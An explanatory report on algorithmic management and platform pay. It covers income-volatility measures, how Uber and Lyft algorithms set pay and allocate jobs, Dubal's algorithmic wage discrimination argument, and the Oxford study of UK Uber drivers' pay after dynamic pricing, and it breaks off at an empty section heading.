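# Algorithmic Pay, Household Income Volatility and Early Signs of AI's Effects on Workers

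## What do algorithmic management and income volatility mean?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning jobs, setting pay, rating workers and removing them. It is best known from platform work, which is paid work that people find and manage through an app or website, such as driving, delivery or freelance projects. Platform workers often struggle to predict their earnings because the number of jobs, and often the price of each one, changes from day to day. Income volatility is how much income moves up and down from one period to the next. Economists study it separately from average income because a household with an adequate yearly income can still run out of money in a bad month. Both concepts matter for studying the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), which could change how steady people's incomes are as well as how large they are.

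### Software in the manager's place

At least 653 labour platforms were operating worldwide in late 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection*, and they differ in how much they let workers decide. Uber's ride-hail software picks a driver for each trip, works out the price and sends the offer to the driver's phone. Drivers with poor passenger ratings can lose access to the app. A courier for DoorDash, an American delivery company, sees a restaurant, a distance and an amount of money, and has a short time to accept or decline. On Upwork, a website for projects such as design and programming, freelancers name their own price and clients choose among them, but software ranks the freelancers in search results and the company deducts a fee. The ranking can make a freelancer's income swing even though the software doesn't set the price.

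Drivers and couriers mostly choose their own hours. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (van Doorn, 2024) discusses an account by the sociologists Steven Vallas and Juliet Schor in which platform companies give up much of their control over schedules and working methods but keep control over pricing and the allocation of tasks. A driver can choose to work on Tuesday evening without knowing how much they will earn.

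Lawmakers have had to define platform work more exactly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) defines a digital labour platform as a service that organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, operates at least partly by electronic means, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or to take or support decisions about them. These include decisions about earnings, "including the pricing of individual assignments". The definition excludes sites whose main purpose is sharing assets or letting private individuals resell goods. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a convention that also covers both in-person and online platforms, though it binds only the countries that ratify it (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No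 193*, 2026).

Algorithmic management has also spread well beyond platforms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software, from allocating schedules to tracking location to keeping a leaderboard of performance. In the United States, 90% said that their firm had adopted at least one tool. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These rates are high partly because the OECD's broad definition includes tools that only collect data about workers and many that involve no AI. The 15 uses also don't include setting pay, although rewarding good performance comes close, so the survey provides little evidence of how many employees have their wages set by software.

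Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reports an audit of 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing labour. It concludes that employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail now use automated systems to calculate individual wages, a practice researchers first documented in ride-hail and food delivery. Because the audit covers sellers, it is better evidence of what employers can buy than of how many workers the practice affects.

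### Level, volatility, predictability and lasting loss

The level of an income is its total, or monthly average, over some period. Its volatility is how much it varies over time. Two people can have the same income level but quite different volatility, and much of the confusion about platform pay comes from using figures for one to argue about the other.

Predictability is how well a worker can foresee pay from what is already known. Volatile pay can be predictable. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) compares a salaried worker who receives a bonus of one month's salary once a year with a worker whose hours each month are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 29% in both cases. Most people with the yearly bonus can plan around it, while the worker with random hours has to guess each month's pay.

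The risk of a lasting loss is the chance that income falls and stays down. Here economists separate transitory changes, which soon reverse, from permanent changes, which last. A courier who loses a week's work to a broken bicycle has suffered a transitory change. If the platform cuts its rates and never restores them, the change is permanent. In the simplest model that Brewer, Cominetti and Jenkins (2025), in *What Do We Know About Income and Earnings Volatility?*, describe, a person's income in period t follows

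log y(t) = p + v(t)

where p is a fixed component that belongs to the person and v(t) is a passing component, unconnected from one period to the next. The inequality of incomes across people, as measured by the variance of log income, is then the variance of p plus the variance of v, and economists read the variance of v as volatility. More elaborate versions let p drift over time, so that a promotion or a pay cut can shift it for good.

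Income volatility can indicate risk, but Brewer and colleagues stress that it is a noisy indicator. Some people choose their ups and downs. A driver who takes August off, for example, has volatile earnings but may have no financial problem. Others expect the change or have savings to cover it. The OECD working paper *Earnings Volatility and its Consequences for Households* notes that workers often find it difficult to predict changes in their earnings or to judge whether a change is temporary.

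### The formulas

Let y0 be pay in one month and y1 pay in the next. The ordinary monthly percentage change is

(y1 − y0) / y0

multiplied by 100. It has two defects. A rise from $2,000 to $4,000 counts as 100% while the fall back to $2,000 counts as only 50%, and the formula breaks down when y0 is zero. The symmetric change, which economists also call the arc percentage change, divides by the average of the two months instead:

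2(y1 − y0) / (y1 + y0)

Under the symmetric formula, the same rise and fall are +67% and −67%. A move from nothing to any positive amount is +200%, and the reverse is −200%. This matters for platform work, where people stop for a month and come back. Ganong and colleagues use the ordinary formula and leave out months with no pay, so their figures describe people who stay in a job. Brewer and colleagues use the symmetric formula, with which researchers can choose whether to count moves in and out of work.

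A year of monthly pay gives eleven changes, and researchers need a single number to summarise them. The median absolute monthly change ignores the direction of each change, lines the changes up by size and takes the middle one. The standard deviation of changes keeps the direction. With n changes d(1) to d(n) and their mean m, it is

√[ ((d(1) − m)² + … + (d(n) − m)²) / n ]

The measure squares the distances, so a few very large changes can dominate it. Ganong and colleagues therefore prefer the median. The worker with one annual bonus has a median change of zero, which fits that worker's steady pay in ordinary months.

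Someone paid weekly gets four pay cheques in about eight months of the year and five in the other four. Their raw monthly totals would show jumps of 25% even if their pay never changed, so Ganong and colleagues use average pay per cheque.

### Three workers

Worker A earns $3,000 every month. Worker B earns $2,000 in January, $4,000 in February, and keeps alternating through December. Worker C earns $3,000 a month from January to June and $2,000 a month from July on.

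| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings over the year | $36,000 | $36,000 | $30,000 |
| Median absolute monthly change | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with symmetric changes | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of symmetric changes | 0% | 66% | 11% |
| Next year's earnings if the pattern holds | $36,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |

B's eleven changes are six rises of 100% and five falls of 50%, so the median size is 100%. If the year had begun with a $4,000 month, there would have been six falls and five rises, and the median would have been 50% for essentially the same pattern. The symmetric formula gives 67% in both cases. C's changes are ten zeros and one cut, which is 33% on the ordinary formula and 40% on the symmetric one, so the median is zero on either formula.

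B earns the same amount as A over the year. C earns $6,000 less than either of them, and will earn another $12,000 less next year if the cut lasts, yet C's median change is the same as A's. The cut raises C's standard deviation to 11%, but a raise from $2,000 to $3,000 would have had the same effect. B's standard deviation is about six times C's, so anyone who ranked the three by volatility alone would send help to B first.

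Whether that would be a mistake depends on liquidity, the money a household can spend at once, such as its bank balance. If B starts the year with $1,000 in the bank, B can spend $3,000 every month just as A does, drawing the account down in the low months and refilling it in the high ones. The same $1,000 would cover C's shortfall for a single month. Without savings or credit, B is short of the rent in January. If B's six high and six low months came in an order B could not foresee, the annual total would still be $36,000, but $1,000 might no longer be enough, since several low months could come in a row.

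In July, B and C both earn $2,000. B's pay has just halved and C's has dropped by a third, but it is impossible to tell from that month's figures that only C's loss will last. The difference starts to appear in August, when B earns $4,000 again. It takes longer to appear in real pay, which does not alternate so regularly.

### From one worker to a household

People pay rent out of household income, which is the earnings of everyone in the home plus benefits and other receipts, minus taxes. Each added source of income can make the total more or less volatile. If B lives with a partner who earns a constant $3,000, their joint earnings move between $5,000 and $7,000, and the symmetric change falls from 67% to 33%. If the partner's good months exactly offset B's bad ones, joint earnings stay constant. But if the partner drives for the same platform and has the same good and bad months, joint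 earnings are as volatile as B's own.

Evidence is mixed on whether combining a household's earnings reduces volatility. Andresen, Kostøl and colleagues (2025), in *Monthly Earnings Volatility and Household Pooling*, find from Norwegian pay histories that it cuts monthly volatility by 12–35%. Ganong and colleagues, using deposits into Chase bank accounts in the United States, find almost no difference in volatility between single jobs and household totals. Their data leave out periods without work and may miss a partner who banks elsewhere, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

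Taxes usually soften swings in take-home pay because the bill rises and falls with earnings. Benefits can do the same if they arrive in the right month. Brewer and colleagues argue that for many low-income British families they do not, because the benefit system counts income over a period that doesn't match the employer's pay period. In the United States, Morduch and Siwicki, in *In and Out of Poverty*, followed 235 low- and moderate-income households month by month for a year. Public and private transfers helped these households mainly by raising their average income, and did less to even it out from month to month.

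### What annual figures miss

Most research on income volatility compares one year with the next. By that measure A and B look identical, because each earns $36,000 in both years. Comparing single months a year apart, as British studies tend to do, also misses the changes in B's monthly income, since B earns $2,000 in both Januaries. About a third of working adults in the United States say their income varies from month to month at least occasionally, according to a 2025 survey reported in CEPR's *Addressing Income Volatility Would Help Millions of Workers*.

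This is because most monthly changes fade quickly. Ganong and colleagues measured this by comparing the variance of pay changes over k months with k times the variance of changes over one month. This ratio would stay at one if every change were permanent, and would fall towards zero as k grew if every change were temporary. For American hourly workers, it fell in a way that fits a carry-over of 0.57 from each month to the next. At that rate, only about 0.001 of a typical change remains after twelve months, so an annual comparison would miss almost all of it.

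Annual data do show C's July cut, but only after the year has ended. If C had earned $3,000 a month the year before, annual income would fall from $36,000 to $30,000. That $6,000 drop is half of what C would lose over a full year at the lower monthly income.

Volatility could be an early sign of AI's effects if firms use AI to vary tasks, hours or prices from week to week while average pay holds up. More workers would then resemble B before many resemble C, and monthly pay records would show the change sooner than annual wages or unemployment figures.

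## How do platform algorithms make pay vary?

A driver's or courier's earnings in a week are the product of three numbers:

weekly earnings = hours logged in × utilisation × pay per engaged hour

Utilisation is the share of logged-in time that a worker spends on paid jobs, and each hour of that paid time is an engaged hour. A driver who logs in for 40 hours, spends 60% of them on jobs and earns £30 per engaged hour makes £720 from 24 engaged hours. If utilisation falls to 50%, the driver has 20 engaged hours and earns £600, although the rate for each job has not changed. To get back to £720, the driver would have to log in for 48 hours or find work at £36 per engaged hour.

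The equation holds by definition, so it cannot explain why a week went badly, though it narrows down the possible causes. An offer on a driver's phone shows the pay for one job, but the driver cannot know how long the wait for the next one will be. Fuel and other costs come out of the total afterwards.

### The pay for each job

In Uber's early American markets, drivers could check the price of a trip against a formula. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) describes a fixed initial charge plus a rate per minute and a rate per mile, with a surge multiplier applied to the fare. Software raised the multiplier above 1 when ride requests exceeded the supply of drivers. Uber deducted its fee and the driver kept the rest.

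Some of the variation under such a formula is predictable. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies a large, unnamed Asian ride-hail company. In one city it charged riders 10 units of currency per trip, 0.38 per minute and 1.9 per mile, and raised the mileage rate to 2.5 between 7 and 10 in the morning. Drivers kept 79.1% of the fare. At those rates, a six-mile, 16-minute trip pays the driver about 21.7 at midday and 24.6 at eight in the morning, or 13% more. Drivers can plan around that difference, but surge pay is much harder to plan around because it depends on how many riders and other drivers are nearby at that moment.

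Lyft, Uber's main American rival, also pays bonuses to drivers who go to areas where it expects a shortage of drivers, as Ong, Freund and Crapis (2021) describe in *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms*. By 2021 the system covered all 320 of Lyft's cities and had generated millions of bonuses.

Uber and Lyft have since replaced the formula with dynamic pay, in which software sets the pay for each job instead of applying a fixed rate for time and distance. Under Uber's version, called "upfront fares", drivers see the pay and destination before accepting a job. This is more than the old system showed them at that point, but they cannot work out how Uber calculated the pay. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that an Uber spokesman did not answer a question about how the algorithm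 calculates fares.

Dynamic pay also separates what the driver earns from what the customer pays. The take rate is the share of the fare that the platform keeps. When it was fixed, pay rose in proportion to the fare. Uber has set fares and pay independently in Britain since 2023, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). On a £20 fare, a driver receives £15 at a take rate of 25% and £11 at 45%. In a small test in Portland, Oregon, Consumer Reports matched riders' and drivers' receipts and found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare.

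When a platform sets rider prices and driver pay separately, it can change one without changing the other. In a University of Chicago thesis, Lai analysed an experiment in which Lyft changed only the rider's price. A higher price reduced demand, and both the supply of drivers and their utilisation fell. A driver whose utilisation fell would earn less that week, even though the pay for each trip had not changed.

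Bonuses for reaching a target, which Uber calls quests, add a jump to the weekly total. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) gives the example of a driver who gets $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver called Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. His next trip would earn him its ordinary pay plus $100, while stopping at 95 would earn him no bonus. The offers also vary between weeks and drivers. Domingo did not get one every week, and in some of the weeks he didn't, his friends did.

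Bonuses averaged $318 in the last quarter of 2025, up from $239 a year earlier, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026), which uses the company's own data on drivers. The 2025 figure is only about $24 a week, but drivers who miss the threshold for a bonus get none of it.

Platforms increasingly use software to allocate bonuses. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Uber automatically divides its budgets for driver bonuses and rider promotions among cities. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (2026) presents a method for allocating bonuses for reaching a target over several days, in which the period, group of people, rule and budget can all change with each request. If platforms adopt such methods widely, workers will find it hard to predict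 next month's bonuses from last month's.

### The number of jobs

Allocation, the choice of which worker gets which job, mainly affects utilisation. The Asian company in Chen, Luo and Yuan's study typically offered each ride to drivers within three kilometres and gave priority to those with higher scores. A driver's score was the total points earned over the past 30 days for hours spent carrying riders, with extra points at certain times of day. The app showed drivers the formula, their score and their rank in the city.

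Every driver worked under the same fare schedule, but those the system favoured earned 8% more per hour. They received more requests, waited less for each one and had passengers who cancelled less often. Differences in location, choice of orders and driving speed did not explain the gap. For the £720 week, 8% is about £58. Because the score covers 30 days, a driver who stops for two weeks because of illness comes back with fewer points, and so may get fewer jobs for some time after recovering.

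Few platforms are as open about their rules. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, an interviewee says experienced workers often complain that new recruits get more orders and better pay. These complaints alone don't show that platforms favour newcomers, though a platform might well do so to keep them from leaving.

On freelance sites such as Upwork, search ranking has much the same effect as job allocation. A freelancer whose rank drops tends to receive fewer enquiries and spend more of the week looking for projects and writing proposals. Lowering their price may bring the work back, but they then earn less per engaged hour.

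Ratings affect both ranking and job allocation. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites research finding that African-American workers receive lower customer ratings, and that these ratings feed into the algorithms that determine access to jobs and pay. Customers' prejudice can therefore reduce a worker's income even if nobody at the platform intends it.

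When a platform removes a worker, the hours in the equation fall to zero. The loss is transitory if the company restores the account after a few days, but otherwise it is permanent unless the worker can find other work. A driver who already works for two apps can move hours to the other one. A freelancer usually has a harder time because reviews and ranking on one site do not transfer to the next.

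### Why higher fares can fail to raise hourly earnings

Utilisation also depends on how many other people are driving. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle followed 36 American cities week by week from June 2014 to January 2017, and Uber changed its base fares in all of them during that time. They estimated what happened after each change, allowing for lasting differences between cities, each city's own trend and events that affected all cities in the same week. They counted all time online as work, and only time with a passenger as utilised. Two of the three were Uber employees and shareholders, though under their contract the company did not review the manuscript.

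After a 10% fare increase, the adjustment ran as follows:

1. Drivers earned more per trip, and their hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week.
2. More people drove, and each of them drove for longer.
3. Riders bought less. Total hours of passenger transport fell by about 2.5%.
4. With more drivers sharing less work, utilisation fell by about 7%. Surge pricing also became rarer, which took about 2% off the average multiplier.

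The combined effect is 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93, or almost exactly 1. By the eighth week, hourly earnings were not clearly different from their level before the increase. A driver who kept working 40 hours a week would go from earning £720 to about £763 straight after the change, then fall back gradually to about £727 after two months.

Fare cuts, which were more common in the data, had the opposite effects. A cut lowers hourly earnings temporarily, even if the new fare is permanent. The work changes for longer, since at the lower fare a driver spends more of each hour carrying passengers to earn about the same money, and so drives more and probably uses more fuel.

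This adjustment depends on easy entry. *Labor Market Equilibration*, an earlier version of the study by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, suggests that hourly earnings return to their old level because drivers can work as many hours as they like and newcomers face few barriers. It also depends on drivers receiving a share of the higher fare, which dynamic pay no longer guarantees.

A more recent change at Lyft had a different result. In February 2024 the company began guaranteeing that drivers would earn at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided each fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) examines 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. Drivers' weekly hours rose by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the estimation method, and utilisation and hourly earnings also rose. The likely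 reason is that demand grew along with supply, as people opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. The fare increases that Hall and his co-authors studied had reduced demand.

The Lyft result may not apply to the whole market. Preliminary estimates suggest that drivers who also worked for other apps responded more strongly, so some of the extra hours probably came from Lyft's competitors.

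### Dubal's argument about algorithmic wage discrimination

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that the way platforms set pay is unfair in itself, whatever happens to average earnings. Her term for it is algorithmic wage discrimination. She defines this as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and that draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply, demand and other factors. The definition includes the allocation of jobs, because allocation does so much to determine hourly pay. Her argument has five premises:

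1. Platform companies hold detailed data on each worker, while workers can only guess how the companies set their pay.
2. This allows a company to treat wages as some sellers treat prices. Such a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay, and a platform could offer each worker as little as that worker will accept.
3. Companies have a motive to use pay in this way. They do not want to give contractors direct orders about their hours, because that could make them employers in law, so they use money to influence when, where and how long people work. Drivers who are waiting cost them little.
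4. As a result, people who do the same work for the same company at the same time can earn different hourly amounts that they cannot predict.
5. American wage law reflects long-standing norms that workers should be able to predict their pay, that the method of calculating it should be fair, and that equal work deserves equal pay.

Dubal concludes that the practice is wrong even when workers earn more than the minimum wage, and that lawmakers should ban it.

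Her evidence comes from more than eight years of fieldwork among drivers in California, most of whom were organising against Uber and Lyft. It is strong evidence of how drivers experience their pay and what they see in the app, but weaker on what goes into the formulas, which neither she nor the drivers could inspect. For example, drivers repeatedly told her that Uber sent them fewer rides as they neared a quest target. A driver waiting for one last trip would notice every quiet spell even if Uber had changed nothing, so settling the claim would require dispatch records.

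The comparison with price discrimination is the most contested part of Dubal's argument, and she says only that companies "perhaps" pay as little as workers will accept. The rest of her case does not depend on it. Even if every driver at the same street corner saw the same fare, quests and job allocation could still make their hourly pay differ, and the drivers would still be unable to check the calculation.

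Researchers also disagree about what equal work means. A 2020 study whose authors included Uber's chief economist found that women driving for Uber earned roughly 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the allocation of riders depended on gender. The study attributed the gap to where and when people drove, their experience with the app, and their speed. Dubal replies that Uber's pay structure makes these factors affect earnings. Uber paid men and women equally if equal work means the same trip, but not if it means an hour of driving.

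Dubal also objects to treating the problem as faulty software. A 2022 White House document on AI and civil rights described cameras in delivery vans that wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them, so the drivers lost a bonus. Dubal points out that the company was Amazon and that the delivery firms rely heavily on such bonuses to cover wages and repairs. More accurate cameras would have corrected the drivers' scores, but their pay would still have depended on a system that Amazon controlled.

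### Pay that varies by job and pay tailored to the person

Platform algorithms can vary pay by job or tailor it to the driver. Pay that varies by job depends on the trip, the place and the time, so any driver in the same position would get the same offer. Tailored pay depends on who the driver is or what they have done before. Both can make weekly earnings volatile, but only tailoring gives two people different pay for an identical job. Drivers can't easily tell the two apart because they rarely see each other's offers.

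Pay varies by job, as the companies' own descriptions of surge pricing and upfront fares show. There is also good evidence that some companies tailor bonuses and job allocation to individual workers. The Asian ride-hail company told its drivers that a personal score determined their priority, and California drivers who compared quests found that the targets and amounts differed.

There is less evidence on tailored fares. Gardner's *What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* describes a test by More Perfect Union, an American campaigning news outlet. Seven drivers sat together in West Hollywood and compared the offers on their phones. In about 45 minutes, Uber offered 46 rides to more than one driver, and the pay offered differed for 29 of them, by an average of 12 cents. On Lyft, the pay offered differed for 31 of 32 rides in about 15 minutes, and the average gap between the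 highest and lowest offer was $1.54.

Since the drivers were in the same place at the same time, location and demand cannot easily explain the gaps. The test does not identify the cause. The company may have based offers on each driver's profile, but trying out prices at random would also produce gaps. Telling the two apart would require following the same drivers for weeks. Random gaps would tend to average out, while a driver whose profile attracted lower offers would lose a little on nearly every trip.

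*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) uses the staggered timing of Uber's 2022 switch to algorithmic pay to estimate its effects. The study, which is at an early stage, finds that average earnings per trip fell, while pay became more personalised and more unequal among drivers. In Britain, Sharp, writing for the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, collected accounts from 11 platform workers. He reports that platforms may now offer different workers different rates for the same job, and that workers can no longer predict accurately what a shift will pay.

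Uber said in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2023) that it does not personalise fares to individual drivers or use their acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history to calculate them. It said drivers of electric cars did receive an extra dollar per ride. Lyft's representative called Dubal's paper "biased". Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup in 2022 that his organisation had no evidence of Uber tailoring pay, but that the company's secrecy made this impossible to verify. The later tests make it more likely that fares differ between drivers, but they do not show that either company works out the lowest amount each driver would accept.

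### How much of the variation do workers choose?

Platforms defend variable pay by arguing that it matches supply to demand. When a concert ends, thousands of people want a ride at once. A higher price persuades some of them to wait or take a train, and it draws drivers towards the venue. A fixed price would leave more people without a ride. Ong and his co-authors found that Lyft's location bonuses shortened pick-up times and reduced cancellations by statistically significant amounts. In the company's internal surveys, the vast majority of drivers preferred the bonuses to the previous system.

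Platforms also argue that workers choose their own hours and value that freedom. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much it is worth to drivers, using data that Uber provided. They let each driver's reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay the driver would accept, change from hour to hour. A driver's surplus is actual pay minus the reservation wage.

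Suppose driving pays £18 an hour, and a driver would work for £10 on a free Tuesday evening but would want £25 on Wednesday, when there are children to look after. A driver who can choose works only on Tuesday and gains a surplus of £8 an hour. If an employer required equal hours on both evenings, the £7 shortfall on Wednesday would reduce the driver's surplus to £1 for every two hours worked.

"The Value of Flexible Work: Evidence from Uber Drivers" uses drivers' actual choices to estimate that the Uber arrangement gives them more than twice the surplus of less flexible ones. It also estimates that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay. This is good evidence that many drivers would not accept a fixed schedule for the pay they had at the time. The paper does not measure what drivers lose by being unable to predict their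 pay during the hours they choose, and its data predate Uber's move to upfront fares.

Workers can value flexible hours and still want steadier pay. The 2024 guarantee had its strongest effects on Lyft drivers who previously had lower earnings and greater income uncertainty, as one would expect if they disliked the uncertainty. But the guarantee may also have raised their pay, so their response cannot be attributed to steadier pay alone.

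Workers who choose flexible hours may also earn less per hour. In Chen, Luo and Yuan's study, drivers who kept short or irregular hours had lower priority for jobs, and so earned less per hour than those with long, regular schedules. The researchers estimate that without the priority system, another 10% of drivers would switch to flexible schedules and be better off, but fares would be about 8% higher.

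Of the three numbers in the earnings equation, workers have the most control over their hours, although bonuses and priority rules push them to work longer. They have some control over utilisation because they can work at busy times, but they can't control how many others do the same or how the platform allocates jobs. A driver's only real choice about the pay for each job is whether to accept the offer.

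The weekly total does not show which of these changed. The driver whose income falls from £720 to £600 may have logged in for 33 hours and 20 minutes instead of 40, at the usual 60% utilisation, perhaps to spend a day with family. Or the driver may have worked the full 40 hours and spent half of them waiting. The bank deposit is the same in both cases, and only a record of hours and jobs would distinguish them. Even that record can be misleading, because some drivers log off early when no jobs are coming in.

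## What do pay records from ride-hail and delivery work show?

Platforms hold records of every hour and job but rarely release them, so most independent evidence about platform pay comes from workers, who have demanded their records under data protection law, linked their driver accounts to a research website or sent in screenshots. These collections are small and come from volunteers. They are good evidence of how a new pay system's effects differ between workers, but weaker evidence of how much one worker's pay changes from month to month.

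### Hourly pay at Uber before and after dynamic pricing

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, did the most detailed British study. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data. People in Britain can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and 258 Uber drivers authorised the group to make these requests for them. Uber typically sent 40 or more files per driver, and together the files covered over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They included the fares passengers paid, which Uber had stopped showing drivers.

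Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. The researchers compared the year before with the year after, and measured hourly pay in two ways because Uber and the British courts disagree about when a driver is working. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that working time includes all the time a driver is logged in and available for trips. Uber pays drivers only for driving to a passenger and carrying them.

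| Average across drivers, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per engaged hour | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Utilisation implied by these figures | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Drivers still had to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these amounts. For someone logged in for 40 hours a week, the fall comes to about £126.

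The last row is approximate because it is the first row divided by the second. It suggests that about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from lower utilisation and the rest from lower pay for time on jobs. This is consistent with the researchers' own measure of waiting time. In most months from 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than with passengers in the car.

Dynamic pricing may not have caused the extra waiting. Drivers who met the researchers blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. If more drivers shared the same number of passengers, utilisation would fall under any pay formula, as it did after the American fare increases described in the previous section.

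### Who lost and who gained

A yearly average can also change because different people are driving. Drivers who joined Uber after the switch had higher hourly pay than those already there, which raised the later average. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the switch to a year after it.

Average pay for these 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07 per logged-in hour. Pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. Binns and colleagues call this 8% drop larger than the 14% drop across all drivers, probably because the 8% is in cash terms. If so, these drivers' loss after inflation was well above 8%.

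The 93 drivers whose pay fell and the 21 whose pay rose had earned similar amounts per hour before the switch. A gap then opened between the two groups and partly closed towards the end of 2024. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers sorted drivers by how their pay had changed. Still, if the system had affected everyone equally, a fifth of drivers would not have gained while the rest lost.

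The two groups of drivers did not differ in hours worked or years of experience. The drivers who did better had accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips Uber offered them, and their share of the fare clustered more tightly around 76%. These small differences could mean that Uber's software gives better offers to drivers who accept more trips, but they would also appear if drivers accepted more trips because their offers were better. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

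### Uber's share of the fare

Before dynamic pricing, Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare. Afterwards the median take rate was 29%, while the mean stayed at about 25%. The median can be higher than the mean because Uber now loses money on some trips. For example, five trips with take rates of 40%, 33%, 29%, 28% and −5% would have a median of 29% and a mean of 25%.

The mean take rate also doesn't show which trips Uber takes more from. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's take rate rose with the fare, and that drivers earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's share was highest. The mean across trips can therefore be lower than Uber's share of total fares. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

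This helps to explain why the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, even though the mean take rate did not change. The increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, and the researchers do not mention adjusting either figure for inflation. They could not use the year before the switch because Uber's files for that year did not include passenger fares.

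The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) reported the rise to 29% but not the unchanged mean. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that the percentage it keeps, averaged over the week, had been stable for several years, though it could vary from week to week and between drivers. The company called some of the study's claims "totally false", said it did not recognise the figures, and added that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it.

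Part of the dispute is about how to calculate Uber's share. Uber first subtracts passenger discounts and outside charges, such as London's congestion charge. Binns and colleagues do not subtract the discounts, since Uber chooses to give them. Uber's claim of a stable average is compatible with the study's mean, but it does not rebut the finding that only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more.

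### Did pay become less predictable?

Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer judge what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this with linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of variables that best fits an outcome. They predicted each trip's pay from more than 60 variables, including its distance, duration, time of day and day of the week. They fitted a model to one year's trips and tested it on another year's.

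They scored each model by R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A score of 1 means that every prediction was exact. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than guessing the average pay for every trip, and a negative score means that it did worse. These are some of the results:

| Year of the trips used to fit the model | Score on 2022 trips | Score on 2023 trips | Score on 2024 trips |
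|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.828 |
| 2021 | 0.837 | −20.1 | 0.434 |
| 2022 | 0.861 | −54.0 | −0.219 |
| 2023 | | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| 2024 | | | 0.891 |

The model fitted to 2022 predicted other trips from 2022 well but did very poorly on 2023. A driver who relied on the previous year's experience would have been similarly misled. A model fitted to 2023, however, did well on 2023 and even better on 2024, which would have been impossible if dynamic pricing had made pay per trip permanently random. The rules seem to have changed suddenly, after which pay followed a new pattern about as closely as it had followed the old one. Binns and colleagues accept that drivers may gradually rebuild their knowledge if the system stays the same.

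Campaigners have described the result more strongly. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the Trades Union Congress, Sharp writes that predictability "collapsed" but does not mention that the models worked again in 2024.

Binns and colleagues write that models based on data from before 2022 did consistently poorly on 2023 and 2024, but in their own table the 2017 model did well on those years, long after Uber had dropped its old rates. If dynamic pricing had ended the old relationship between distance, time and pay, the 2017 model should have failed too.

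A change in Uber's record-keeping may partly explain the drop in the model's score. The meaning of the passenger-fare field changed in February 2022 and appears to have changed back a year later. A model that learned from that field in 2022 would have made very poor predictions in 2023 even if pay had followed the same rules. The score of −54 means the model's squared errors were 55 times those from guessing the average, which looks more like a few wildly wrong predictions than a general loss of accuracy. The researchers do not list all their variables, so this explanation remains a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the size of the drop as a measure of how unpredictable pay became.

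The test also covers only pay per trip, predicted for trips whose distance and duration are already known. Weekly earnings also depend on waiting time, so they could have become harder to predict even as pay per trip became easy to predict again.

### How far the Oxford findings reach

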